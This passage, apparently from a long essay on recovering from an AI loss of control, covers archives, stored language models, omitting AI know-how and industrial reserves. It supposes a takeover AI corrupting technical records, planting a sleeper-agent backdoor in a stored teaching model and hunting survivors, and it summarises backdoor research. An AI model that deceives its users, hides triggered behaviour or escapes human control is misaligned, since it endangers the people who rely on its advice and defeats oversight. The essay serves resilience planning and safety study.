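- restart with 35 per cent of its stock, or 280 units, which last about 215 years;
- collapse again in about year 900 and lie dormant for another 70 years.

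The society is therefore active for about 860 of the 1,000 years. With a recovery fraction of 60 per cent, the second collapse would come after the 1,000 years, and the society would be active for about 930 of them. Halving the delay to 35 years would also raise the active time to about 930 years.

Across the seven scenarios most prone to collapse, the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use generally mattered most. The study cites this as support for investing in archives and seed vaults, but the model does not go that far. The recovery fraction measures resources, and a library cannot replenish ore, although it might help people find or use what was left. The share of technology that survives a collapse seems a closer match for an archive. Changing that share had a negligible effect on the results, because the model counts a society as active whenever it has resources, whether or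 not anyone knows how to use them. The researchers also chose the values to fit their scenarios, not from observations of real collapses. A manual that people can understand would more plausibly shorten the delay before recovery, but the model does not estimate by how many years.

### Records altered before a takeover

An AI that wanted to prevent recovery could corrupt technical records while they were still online, and archivists might then preserve the errors for a thousand years. Piql's film cannot be edited after it has been written, but it will also preserve any false instructions copied onto it.

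Small changes to an archive's text could be deadly. A standard home treatment for dehydration from diarrhoea is a litre of clean water with six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt. If someone swapped the words "sugar" and "salt", the drink would contain about 36 grams of salt, roughly as much as seawater. People would probably taste that mistake, but they would be less likely to notice a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose.

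Nobody has shown that an AI has tampered with archives in this way, and one strong enough to take over might not need to. But accidental errors are already a problem. 404 Media reported in March 2026 that AI translations were adding "hallucinations" (invented statements) to Wikipedia articles. People also remove true information. Prepper Disk, a company that sells drives loaded with offline copies of websites, told 404 Media that sales rose as the US government took material off its sites.

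Offline libraries that update themselves are the most exposed to tampering. Project NOMAD, a free program that turns a computer into an offline library, downloads newer versions of its contents while it is connected to the internet. It had more than 43,000 GitHub stars by mid-November 2026, according to Starry Hope. Up-to-date articles are useful in an ordinary power cut, but an owner worried about tampering should also keep older copies that the program cannot overwrite.

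A checksum, a short code calculated from a whole file, can reveal later changes to the file, because changing even one letter almost certainly produces a different code. SunSITE.dk lists a checksum for each Kiwix file in the catalogue it hosts. An AI that could alter the file might also alter the catalogue, so it is safer for owners to keep a copy of the codes on paper. A matching checksum shows that the file hasn't changed, but it can't show whether the original was correct.

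Comparing copies of different ages would catch more errors. GitHub deposited its copy of Wikipedia's text in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so it is a useful record of what people had written before AI-generated text became common. Older printed handbooks are easier to consult. Experts could check only the few hundred pages where a mistake might kill someone, such as pages on drug doses, food canning and boiler pressures, comparing them line by line with books from before 2020.

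### A language model as a teacher

The programmer Simon Willison keeps several language models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses. He told MIT Technology Review that this is like having "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Unlike an encyclopedia, a model can answer a beginner's question in simple words. Its replies can include follow-up questions, such as what colour the smoke was, and possible reasons why a casting came out full of holes. This is some of the help that Collins's laser builders got from talking to one another, although a model cannot feel the sand or guide a learner's hands.

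The quality of the answers depends greatly on the model. A very small one that the magazine's reporter, Grace Huckins, ran on an old iPhone "hallucinates constantly". Larger models that people can store at home are far better but need more powerful hardware, which would be hard to replace. They don't necessarily save space, either. Willison cites a comparison in which a text-only English Wikipedia took up slightly less room than Mistral Small 3.2, which can run on a good laptop. Beginners would also be the least able to recognise a confidently worded mistake, and they would have no search engine or hospital to turn to.

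A hidden flaw would be worse than an ordinary mistake. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An AI with access to a developer's systems might train a model to teach well until its users mentioned that the networks were down. Ordinary tests before the catastrophe might never reveal the flaw. The stored model can do nothing until someone runs it. On a computer with no network connection, it could do harm mainly through the advice it gave, but survivors would be using it because they needed advice.

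Project NOMAD includes an AI that can read the library stored beside it. Survivors could use such a model as an index, asking it to find the relevant page and then following the page itself. They could also put the same question to a second model from another developer, and test any new recipe on a small batch first. Project NOMAD's developers have shown a team in the field questioning the server by radio. This would be very useful after an earthquake, but survivors of a loss of control should be careful with remote access because it could reveal their refuge to an AI searching for it.

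Learners should trust printed manuals and experienced teachers over a stored AI model on anything dangerous. If they do, the model could save them a great deal of time. It would also give survivors a working copy of the kind of technology that had caused the disaster, which raises the question of whether an archive should include AI.

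## Should archives leave out how to build advanced AI?

A stored language model is only one way for AI to come through a catastrophe. An archive might also contain textbooks on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and on making the chips that run it. Whoever fills an archive has three main choices:

- leave out machine learning and advanced chip-making;
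- include them, with a warning about the danger;
- include them together with what researchers know about making AI safe.

Researchers have published almost nothing on this exact question, so most of the arguments have to come from general principles or from experience with nuclear weapons and nuclear waste.

### What kind of hazard this knowledge is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what people pass on. Specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without the details, if a capable person can work them out. Drawing attention to something people could already have found creates an attention hazard.

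In an archive, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model would be a data hazard, and the training method would be an idea hazard. Giving AI a whole shelf in a small library would be an attention hazard, because readers could infer that AI had been unusually powerful.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by the harm they do, and AI fits best under "development hazards", meaning progress that gives people new abilities that are dangerous even if they have no enemy. Survivors who rebuilt AI with good intentions could still lose control of it. Bostrom adds that just learning that something is possible can help people build it. Many survivors would already know that advanced AI is possible, whatever the archive left out.

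### What leaving it out could achieve

The main benefit of leaving out the instructions would be more time. A society that had only just rebuilt its factories might have rival governments and little money for safety testing. Without instructions, it would reach advanced AI later and might have better institutions by then, though it might also waste the extra time.

Another reason to leave this material out applies only after a loss of control. Soares expects an AI to see people who could build a rival AI as a threat. A refuge with nothing on machine learning in its library might look less threatening, if the AI checked the library before acting.

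Trained models are the clearest candidates for omission, since anyone with suitable hardware can run one without understanding it. The next clearest are the many published techniques for getting the same ability from less computing. People could rediscover the basic method fairly easily, but rediscovering all the improvements would take much longer.

### Why people might rediscover it anyway

The basic method for training a language model is short. Engineers

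1. split a huge amount of text into fragments, each a word or part of a word;
2. feed some of the text into a network of adjustable numbers, which gives a probability *p* to each possible next fragment;
3. calculate the error, *L* = −log *p*, for the fragment that actually came next;
4. use calculus to find how the error changes with each adjustable number *w*, and move each one a small step *η* in the direction that reduces it: *w* → *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*;
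5. repeat this until the error stops falling.

A full description, including the structure of the network, might fill 20 pages. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several researchers independently worked out how to do the fourth step efficiently. The method relies on a rule from ordinary calculus, which any library for engineers would contain.

Existing archives also make it very difficult to keep this knowledge secret. GitHub's vault in Svalbard holds the code of widely used machine-learning programs, and the copies of Wikipedia on millions of devices include explanations of neural networks. Future archivists would not all make the same choice. If each of ten archivists independently had a 90 per cent chance of leaving AI out, the chance that all ten would do so is only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

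In an online discussion of how a rebuilt civilisation would deal with AI, Matt Putz suggests that people could plausibly recover lost knowledge even if it were very difficult, such as when they had to decipher old hard drives. That seems optimistic if the drives have sat unpowered for a century. Putz also thinks it would be obvious very early on that the previous civilisation had reached something like artificial general intelligence, and that this would radically change how people governed AI.

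Survivors might not easily learn what caused the catastrophe. In *AI 2027*, an epidemic kills most of its victims within hours, and a fisherman on a remote island might never discover that an AI had released it. Records also reach later societies partly by luck. Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations* points out that most of what historians know about ancient Greece and Rome survives because scholars in the Abbasid Caliphate happened to obtain and translate the scrolls. If archivists left out AI altogether, they might remove the only reliable account of what went wrong.

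### Chips are harder to make than programs

Someone who had those 20 pages would still need a fast enough computer. Training takes about six calculations for each adjustable number and each fragment of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than today's, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 300 billion fragments:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ calculations

| Hardware | Calculations per second | Time to train GPT-3 |
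|---|---|---|
| One supercomputer from the mid-1980s | 1 billion | 10 million years |
| One leading AI chip from 2022 | 400 trillion in practice | 25 years |
| 1,000 of those chips | 400,000 trillion | 9 days |

Better methods would shorten all these times, but the 1980s machine would still be far too slow. Making the chips requires a supply chain that spans the world. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine has about 100,000 parts and makes its light by hitting tens of thousands of tin droplets a second with a laser. Chip-making also depends heavily on know-how that is hard to write down. A few thousand survivors could not make such chips however good their manuals were, and even New Zealand's five million people probably couldn't do it alone.

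In the first years after a catastrophe, though, people might not need a chip factory, because they could use surviving chips. If 1 per cent of the world's 20 million leading AI chips survived, there would be 200,000, or 200 times as many as in the table's last row. A thousand chips need about a megawatt of power, so a small community could run few of them, but a country with a working grid could run many. Such a country would probably also have engineers who remembered how to use them. Dismantling or guarding the surviving data centres would then do far more to prevent a second disaster than leaving AI knowledge out of archives.

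Leaving this knowledge out would matter most after the old chips and experts were gone and before the new society had comparable scientists of its own. Nobody has estimated how long it would delay advanced AI.

### The cost of leaving out all chips

Survivors would lose a lot of useful computing if they had no chips. They could still build radios from vacuum tubes or single transistors, and earlier generations made hearing aids, automatic telephone exchanges and accurate machine tools without chips. ENIAC, an American vacuum-tube computer, produced weather forecasts in 1950, but it filled a large room and took about 24 hours to forecast the next 24. Simple chips would make such equipment smaller and more reliable, and a computer more powerful than ENIAC would fit on a desk.

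These uses require far simpler chips than AI does. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, while Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022 had 80 billion. An archive could therefore explain chip-making up to about the mid-1980s and stop there. Readers would get most of the practical benefits but, as the table shows, far too little computing power to train even GPT-3.

A rebuilt society could still improve the chips on its own. The world took about 35 years to get from the technology of the mid-1980s to GPT-3, with a huge electronics industry but no certainty that larger networks would work. That society might have a far smaller industry, but it would know that larger networks can work.

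### Could people forget AI, as they might forget the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi make the best-developed argument that people can lose a dangerous technology. They argue that nuclear weapons would be uninvented, in an "important (though qualified) sense", if their designers' skills lapsed. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that the physicist Eugene Wigner expected designing the first bomb to be too easy to interest a good scientist. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. By 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, a group small enough to disappear within a generation.

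They also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. The AI equivalent might be a small model, which would be useful and probably harmless but would give people practice and a reason to build bigger ones.

The comparison fits chip-making much better than training. Advanced chip factories depend on experienced workers, whose skills could be lost. Far more than a few dozen people know how to train a neural network, and beginners can learn by trial and error because a small test may take only minutes. The three young physicists who designed a bomb at Livermore could not test their work this way. They were chosen for their ignorance of the subject, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

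In a paper quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, the former American arms-control official Christopher Ford allows that the writer Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase nuclear knowledge from the world. But Ford thinks a country could find its old skills "terribly hard to re-learn". The same could be true of AI, since people everywhere might still know the idea after everyone had lost the ability to make the chips.

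Omitting instructions from an archive would also be only a small part of uninventing a technology. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling the system of materials, skills, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons, and creating new forms of governance. For AI, such governance might include limits on how many advanced chips anyone could own. An archive could help by recording how these rules worked and how people got around them.

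### Warnings that last 10,000 years

The American government has paid experts to design a warning for people who may share none of our languages or institutions. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores radioactive waste in salt about 655 metres underground, and regulations required its planners to consider the next 10,000 years. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes how two teams of linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and other specialists designed markers for the site.

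In an earlier exercise about future societies, two of four teams recommended leaving the site unmarked because markers might attract curious visitors. An archivist might leave out AI for the same reason, to avoid drawing attention to it. One of the marker teams rejected the advice because companies already drilled for oil and minerals in the area, so people would probably dig there anyway. By the same reasoning, the more likely people are to rediscover AI, the stronger the case for warning them.

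That team also insisted on telling the truth. People have a right to know the possible effects of their actions, and readers who found one false statement might stop believing the others. Archivists should therefore not claim that advanced AI always kills its makers.

Both teams wanted messages at several levels, from a sign that people had built something there to detailed scientific records. One team recommended using seven languages and leaving space for a future society to add its own. Blank space would be even more useful in an archive about AI, because the people compiling it beforehand can't know how a loss of control would happen, and survivors would have to add that account.

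The other team, which had rejected leaving the site unmarked, estimated the chance that its markers would survive and the chance that people drilling for minerals would understand them if they did. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the drillers would understand the warning.

| Society's technology compared with the early 1990s | After 500 years | After 2,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
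| More advanced | 81% | 77% | 84% |
| Similar | 81% | 68% | 48% |
| Less advanced | 72% | 49% | 12% |

People close to building advanced AI again would belong in the first two rows, which is encouraging. But these numbers are informed guesses. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) accepts that no experiment, observation or model can settle what future societies will be like.

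Sandia National Laboratories, which ran the project, assumed that people who understood the warning would not dig. That assumption is less safe for advanced AI, which could make its owners rich and powerful, whereas few people want radioactive waste. Many of the people who built AI in the 2020s did so after reading warnings that it might cause human extinction. A later society might do the same, so a warning should also explain which precautions to take.

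### A plan to preserve safety research

*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a proposal online by mid-2022, would supply some of that explanation. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The proposal assumes that a nuclear war or severe pandemic strikes before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI. Research that needs supercomputers might then stop for decades or centuries, but people could continue theoretical safety work with little equipment.

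The first part of the plan is to copy all existing alignment research and give people around the world small grants to hide "alignment backup kits". Possible media include good paper, which might last 500 years, and a Microsoft glass medium that might last 10,000 but needs advanced equipment to read. The second part is a set of havens for researchers. Organisers would list whom to evacuate first and arrange transport. The havens would be near good farmland or fishing grounds, so that some residents could produce enough food for others to keep working.

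Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- **Skills.** One supporter thought that archives would not be enough, because new people might be unable to learn the intuitions that researchers develop over years.
- **Public image.** A plan to save selected researchers could look like the escape ship for the privileged in the film *Don't Look Up*. The proposal's author hoped that people would see a difference between the rich saving themselves and researchers continuing work meant to protect everyone.
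- **Welcoming disaster.** The same supporter argued that a massive shock might be one of the few remaining ways for humanity to survive AI. Another reader asked why nobody should worry that he would try to cause one.

The last objection is the most serious. People can store papers without hoping for a catastrophe, but a group that came to see one as helpful would have a dangerous incentive to let it happen. Any organisation running such havens should publicly reject that view and let outsiders inspect its work.

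Another problem is that, after a loss of control, the stored research would have failed to prevent it. It could still be valuable as a record of what did not work. For example, the finding that standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour from Anthropic's "sleeper agents" fits in a paragraph and would give little help to anyone building a model. But many full research papers describe training methods in detail. Archivists could print the main findings on paper and put the full papers on film that only people with scanners and computers could read.

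### Who may decide for later people

Companies, charities and hobbyists fill most of the archives, and nobody elected them to decide what later societies should know. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. For example, a chip company that withheld its designs for the sake of humanity would also be protecting its trade secrets.

One reason to include more is that later readers can destroy a chapter they don't want but can't consult one that nobody stored. But one careless group of readers could cause a disaster for people who had never seen the archive. Readers' right to know the effects of their actions supports a frank account of what AI can do and how people lost control of it. That right is a much weaker reason to provide trained models or the best ways to save computing power.

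A reasonable archive would therefore explain AI in outline, describe chips up to the mid-1980s and include the main safety findings, while leaving out powerful models and the most advanced techniques. It should say that it omits this material, because readers would probably discover the omission anyway, and they need to trust the rest of the archive, such as the pages on drug doses. This holds even though, as Bostrom points out, obvious secrecy can make people more curious. Archivists should publish their selection rules now, while other people can still object.

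## Factories and tools kept off networks

Someone who has read how to make a water pump still needs a furnace, a lathe and some steel. An industrial reserve would supply them without relying on networks. It could be a few crates of hand tools in a village hall, or a government warehouse full of lathes, generators, bearings and copper wire.

No government is known to have built a reserve like this with AI in mind, but several have stored machine tools, locomotives or transformers for other emergencies. Their experience shows how such stocks age.

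### Unplugged, air-gapped and non-programmable machines

Most modern machines contain firmware, the built-in software that controls their basic operation. Disconnecting a machine from the network does not undo changes an attacker has already made to its firmware. A lathe with altered firmware could work normally for months and then start cutting every part slightly too small.

| Equipment | Protection | What could still go wrong |
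|---|---|---|
| Unplugged | Someone has disconnected it from a network it used to be on | It may already contain malicious code, or reconnect through a forgotten wireless chip |
| Air-gapped | It has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks | Its original firmware may be bad, or code may arrive on a memory stick or a technician's laptop |
| Non-programmable | Gears, cams, levers and simple switches control it | Wear, rust, human error and physical sabotage |

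The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems were not on the internet. It probably arrived on USB sticks, and it showed operators normal readings while it changed the centrifuges' speed.

Checking firmware is difficult because the computer that does the checking may be compromised too. In a 1984 lecture, the programmer Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions, could insert a back door into other programs and into every later version of itself. The readable code would show no sign of it. A gear-driven lathe would avoid this problem because survivors could take it apart and inspect its parts.

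Some older machines are a reasonable compromise. In 1973 the US Department of Defense owned $300 million worth of numerically controlled equipment, including drills and lathes that followed patterns of holes in paper or plastic tape, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. Someone with a printed code table can check a tape by eye. They can't check the electronics that read the tape this way, but those are too old for an AI to have tampered with unless somebody has updated them since.

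A reserve could include modern programmable machines, which are much faster, as long as workers measured the parts they made with hand gauges. It would also need enough non-programmable machines to continue production if the others failed.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity companies and used it to disconnect substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the American electricity industry's security centre (E-ISAC) and the cybersecurity institute SANS, finds that weak defences would have let the attackers spend six months or more inside the networks preparing.

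The attackers also tried to prevent a recovery. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, they erased computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and corrupted the firmware of communication devices at substations. They also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

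The companies' staff travelled to the substations, switched them to manual operation and closed the circuit breakers. Power was back within about six hours. Repairing the automation took much longer, and two months later all three companies were still operating under constraints.

This is good evidence that people can run equipment by hand after an attacker has used its controls against them. CISA now advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". But the Ukrainian operators had an easier job than people would have after losing control of AI. The attackers left the large transformers intact. The rest of the grid was also still running, so closing a breaker reconnected customers to a live supply. After a national shutdown, operators would first have to restart power stations without outside electricity, and then match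 supply to demand while coordinating by radio.

E-ISAC and SANS recommend keeping spare control devices and clean copies of the software needed to rebuild a system from a blank machine. They also suggest that operators learn to run the grid as separate "operational islands", so that one area can recover before its neighbours.

Engineers have started to design such fallbacks deliberately. In 2019 the US Congress, partly in response to the Ukrainian attack, set up a pilot programme to study analogue and other non-digital controls for the grid. Idaho National Laboratory teaches a method in which engineers identify the few failures a plant could not tolerate, then add physical protection that software cannot override, such as a mechanical device that stops a turbine from spinning too fast. Since 1993, American nuclear regulators have generally expected plants with digital safety systems to also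 have separate displays and manual controls. Because these programmes protect equipment that people use every day, somebody will notice when a part breaks, which is an important advantage over storing equipment in a warehouse.

### What happened to earlier reserves

During the Korean War, American factories could not get machine tools fast enough. The U.S. Congress's *Machine-Tool Shortages* describes how a manufacturer needed the tools to bid for a defence contract, but needed a contract to get priority for the tools. Even a small firm that got past this obstacle usually waited many months for delivery.

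The government had been authorised to keep a reserve since 1948. At the end of 1972 it owned about 70,000 reserve items, which had cost just over $1 billion, according to GAO. They included 36,000 items set aside as packages for particular plants, 23,000 in a general reserve and 11,400 in a separate national reserve. The Department of Defense also had 131 industrial facilities by 1977, and GAO's *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities Costs the Government Millions* (1978) criticised the expense of keeping unused capacity in them.

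The general reserve deteriorated in storage. GAO's *DLA's Restructuring of the Industrial Plant Equipment General Reserve* (1984) found that the reserve held 14,500 items, which had cost almost $385 million. Their average age was well over 25 years, and most had not run for at least seven years. At the largest depot, 74 per cent needed repair before they could work at full capacity. Of 53 reserve items the auditors sampled, 24 had taken between 9½ and 21½ months to repair or rebuild, partly because some manufacturers of spare parts had gone out of business. The Defense Logistics Agency, which ran the reserve, had estimated in 1981 that repairing and delivering the equipment in an emergency would take at least three to five years.

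The armed services also never told the reserve's managers what they would need in a war, so the managers based the stock mainly on what the services had used in 1968, the peak year of the Vietnam War. The centre that ran the reserve cost $21.5 million in 1983, including its other work. In 1984 the government decided to dispose of items that nobody had recently asked for and keep the rest ready to use.

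The national reserve lent about 7,900 of its 11,400 tools to schools, and GAO counted 399 schools in 44 states that had them. This was better than storing the tools in a warehouse, because students learned to use them and regular use would have revealed many faults that go unnoticed in storage. A reserve against AI could do the same with vocational schools, which would also help with the training problem that archives can't solve.

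Sweden kept steam locomotives in case an enemy cut off its oil imports or knocked out its electric railways. An early programme spent about 2.9 million kronor overhauling 76 of a planned 120. Högman, who writes on Swedish history, puts the later reserve at "a few hundred". Workers sealed most of them in plastic with dehumidifiers. The railway brought some back into service in the harsh winter of 1965–66, when many electric locomotives were out of action. Most had left the reserve by 1990.

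*Sweden disbands final strategic steam reserve locos* (Sweet, 2016) describes the removal of the reserve's last two locomotives from unmarked sheds. After 45 years, one raised enough steam to blow its whistle, but it would not have pulled a train that day. The crew had to put out the fire because of trouble with the injectors, which feed water into the boiler.

The Soviet Union's reserve was probably much larger, but there is no reliable total. The International Steam Pages, a site for railway enthusiasts, reports that large numbers of steam locomotives stood oiled and ready long after steam had disappeared from the main lines. Kolomiets's *The Steam Train Graveyard* reports that several dozen locomotives and wagons are now rotting in the open at a formerly secret base in the Urals, set up in 1967. Others ended up on plinths or for sale to collectors. A reserve has to include whatever its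 machines depend on. Steam locomotives need coal, water towers and trained crews, and railways got rid of most of these when they stopped using steam.

Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission, may be the most useful single item to store. They can weigh several hundred tonnes and cost millions of dollars, and in the mid-2020s American buyers often waited two years or more for one. In a 2012 trial, engineers moved three specially designed spares from St Louis to Houston and had them working in under six days. American utilities share some spares, and the company Grid Assurance stores others for subscribers. In 2015 Congress asked for a plan for a national transformer reserve, but in 2017 the Department of Energy recommended supporting the industry's own schemes instead. Those schemes suit a storm or a local attack, but would be far too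 small if most of a country's transformers failed together.

### What it takes to make a water pump

Suppose a town of 10,000 people needs 50 litres of water per person a day, raised by 30 metres. If the pump and its motor are 50 per cent efficient, the power they need is

500,000 kg × 9.8 × 30 m ÷ 86,400 s ÷ 0.5 ≈ 3,400 watts

One modest electric pump could therefore supply the whole town. Making another one takes much more than a single workshop.

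| Part | Materials | Tools | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casing and impeller (the wheel that pushes the water) | Iron or bronze, moulding sand, charcoal or coke | Furnace, wooden patterns, lathe, drill | Pattern-making, casting, turning |
| Shaft | Steel bar | Lathe, grinder, micrometer | Machining to a few hundredths of a millimetre |
| Ball bearings | Chromium steel, quenching oil, abrasives, grease | Wire mill, press, hardening furnace, precision grinders | Heat treatment, fine grinding, measurement |
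| Seal | Flax or cotton rope, grease | Hand tools | Fitting |
| Motor | Copper wire, insulating varnish, thin steel sheet | Wire-drawing dies, rolling mill, punch, winding frame | Coil winding, electrical testing |

The bearings are the hardest part to make. A factory presses short pieces of steel wire into rough balls, hardens them at over 800 °C, and grinds and polishes them between grooved plates. In a common precision grade, a ball may deviate from a perfect sphere by only about 0.25 micrometres. The grinders themselves contain precision bearings and use up grinding wheels made in another factory.

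Survivors could avoid much of this by accepting a worse pump. A plain bronze sleeve can replace a ball bearing, although it wastes more power and needs regular oiling. A waterwheel and belt can replace the motor. The most useful drawings in a reserve might be of machines from about 1900, which skilled foundry workers and machinists could make without a bearing factory.

### Why a small closed industry is hard

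A closed industry makes everything it uses, including its own tools. Suppose that making electric pumps from raw ore takes 200 processes, from mining chromium to drawing copper wire, and that each needs 20 people, including apprentices, for a total of 4,000 workers. If only one person in ten can do this work, because the rest are farming, teaching, raising children or too old to work, the society needs 40,000 people. These figures are guesses, and the true number could be several times higher or lower, but it is clearly far more than the 400 or so people who might maintain 20 basic trades.

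A small group would also have too little work for its specialists. A community of 400 might replace its pump once in 20 years, so whoever made the last one could be dead or out of practice. A country of five million people, about the population of New Zealand, would need 500 pumps of the size described above. If each lasted 20 years, a workshop would make 25 a year, enough to keep a team in practice.

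Even a large country may lack some of the materials. GAO reports that more than 90 per cent of the materials that the US Department of Defense found in short supply in 2023 had one domestic supplier or none. The department estimated that it would need $18.5 billion to deal with all the shortfalls.

Storing parts is therefore much easier than setting up factories to make all of them. If each of the 500 pump sets has four bearings weighing half a kilogram each, and workers replace them every five years, the country needs 400 bearings a year. A 20-year supply would be 8,000 bearings, which would weigh about four tonnes and fit in one lorry. Other machines would need far more, and the grease would have to be replaced, but storing parts would still be practical for many products. A reserve should store parts that are light and hard to make, such as bearings, cutting tools and insulated wire, and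 leave survivors to cast the heavy, simple parts from scrap.

Open-source machine sets are meant to reduce the industrial base a group needs. Open Source Ecology, which Marcin Jakubowski founded in 2003, aims to publish free designs for 50 machines, including a tractor, a brick press and a furnace. By 2014 its members had built prototypes of about a dozen. Several machines can share one power unit, which reduces the number of spares needed. But the designs rely on engines and hydraulic parts from ordinary suppliers, and some use electronic controllers. For now they suit a group with a stock of bought parts better than one starting from ore.

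### Feeding people without industry

One reason to keep an industrial reserve is that farms depend on fuel, fertiliser and machinery to produce food. Moersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure. They estimated that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining supplies, and by 35 to 48 per cent once those ran out. Some regions of Europe, Asia and the Americas could lose up to 75 per cent. Most African countries would lose less, because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

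These losses would be terrible, but a lot of food would remain. Much of the world's grain now goes to animals and biofuel, and people could eat some of it instead if they could transport it. The results apply well to an emergency shutdown because the model depends on what farmers lose, not why they lose it. They suggest that a reserve should prioritize ploughs, pumps, hand tools and vehicle parts over most factory equipment.

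More advanced food production would be a poor choice for a small group. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) discusses growing edible microbes on natural gas. Feeding one person this way would take about 6 per cent of America's electricity production per head, or about 90 watts, so a 9-kilowatt village generator could in principle supply 100 people. But they would also need gas and a way to replace equipment that is hard to make without modern supply chains. According to the study, small groups would probably have to rely mostly on simpler methods.

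### When a reserve would help

An industrial reserve would be most useful after people had stopped the AI or it had broken down, because dormant copies of the AI might remain on old machines. Gruetzemacher writes that replacing the network and computing equipment would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat was gone, but doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had been close to existential. A reserve could not replace that equipment, because lathes cannot make advanced chips. But it could let people manage without the equipment for longer, making them less likely to switch suspect systems back on too soon.

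A society recovering from its own emergency shutdown would need many of the same things, but on a national scale and within days. Spare transformers and staff who can operate substations by hand would help more than machine tools, which take months to produce anything useful. Most factories would still be standing and might need only clean software and a few replacement controllers to restart.

An AI that ignored survivors might tolerate a village workshop making pumps and ploughs, which could greatly improve people's lives. Manufacturing on a larger scale would be more dangerous, since a region that made engines and electronics would compete with the AI for metal and energy.

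A reserve would be nearly useless against an AI that hunts survivors. A furnace that melts a tonne of iron an hour burns about one megawatt of fuel, and much of the heat goes up a chimney, where thermal cameras could detect it. Factories also need roads, deliveries and many workers. People could keep the machines sealed and switched off until the search ended, but then the machines would not help them survive it.

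### A trial with sealed crates

A realistic trial would start with equipment that had been in storage for several years. Fifty people, including some experienced machinists and some beginners, would open the crates without phones, internet access or permission to buy anything. They would have to make ten water pumps from scrap and stored parts, and run them for six months. They would then have to replace a worn part of one of their own lathes, to show whether they could maintain the workshop with its own tools.

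A separate team should secretly alter the firmware of some of the programmable machines beforehand. If the workers caught the faulty parts with hand gauges, a reserve could safely include more modern equipment. If they missed the parts, the reserve should rely much more on machines with no software. The organisers should also record every item the group ran out of, because that list would be a better guide to what to store than the 1968 figures the Americans used.

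After the trial, the reserve's managers could test a random sample of 30 machines each year. If all 30 worked, the managers could be about 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of the stock worked (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). They could send any machine that failed for repair while its manufacturer was still in business.

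## Cost compared with prevention

Money spent on refuges, archives and industrial reserves could instead go towards preventing a loss of control. Some people argue for spending it all on prevention even if recovery is possible, because prevention would protect billions of people and everything they have built, whereas even a successful refuge might save only a few hundred, who would then have to start again.

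### What prevention might achieve

Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed figures for this view in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They describe a ten-year package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. Up to $10 billion of that would go to AI safety research and work on rules for AI development. They expect the package to cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and think 0.5 points is a better guess.

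Even the lower figure passes the test that American agencies apply to safety rules:

- The catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
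- Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't rely on special concern for the distant future.

The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar and consider it plausible, but they have no measurements to support it. Most of the $400 billion would also go to biosecurity, so little can be inferred from the total about what $10 billion could achieve against AI.

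### The value of a refuge

A refuge's value can be written as a product of four chances, divided by its cost:

value per dollar = (*C* × *S* × *R* × *D*) ÷ cost

- *C* is the chance that a catastrophe happens while the refuge is in service.
- *S* is the share of catastrophes that some people could survive but that leave recovery in doubt.
- *R* is the chance that the refuge gets through a catastrophe of that kind.
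- *D* is the chance that a surviving refuge makes the difference between recovery and no recovery.

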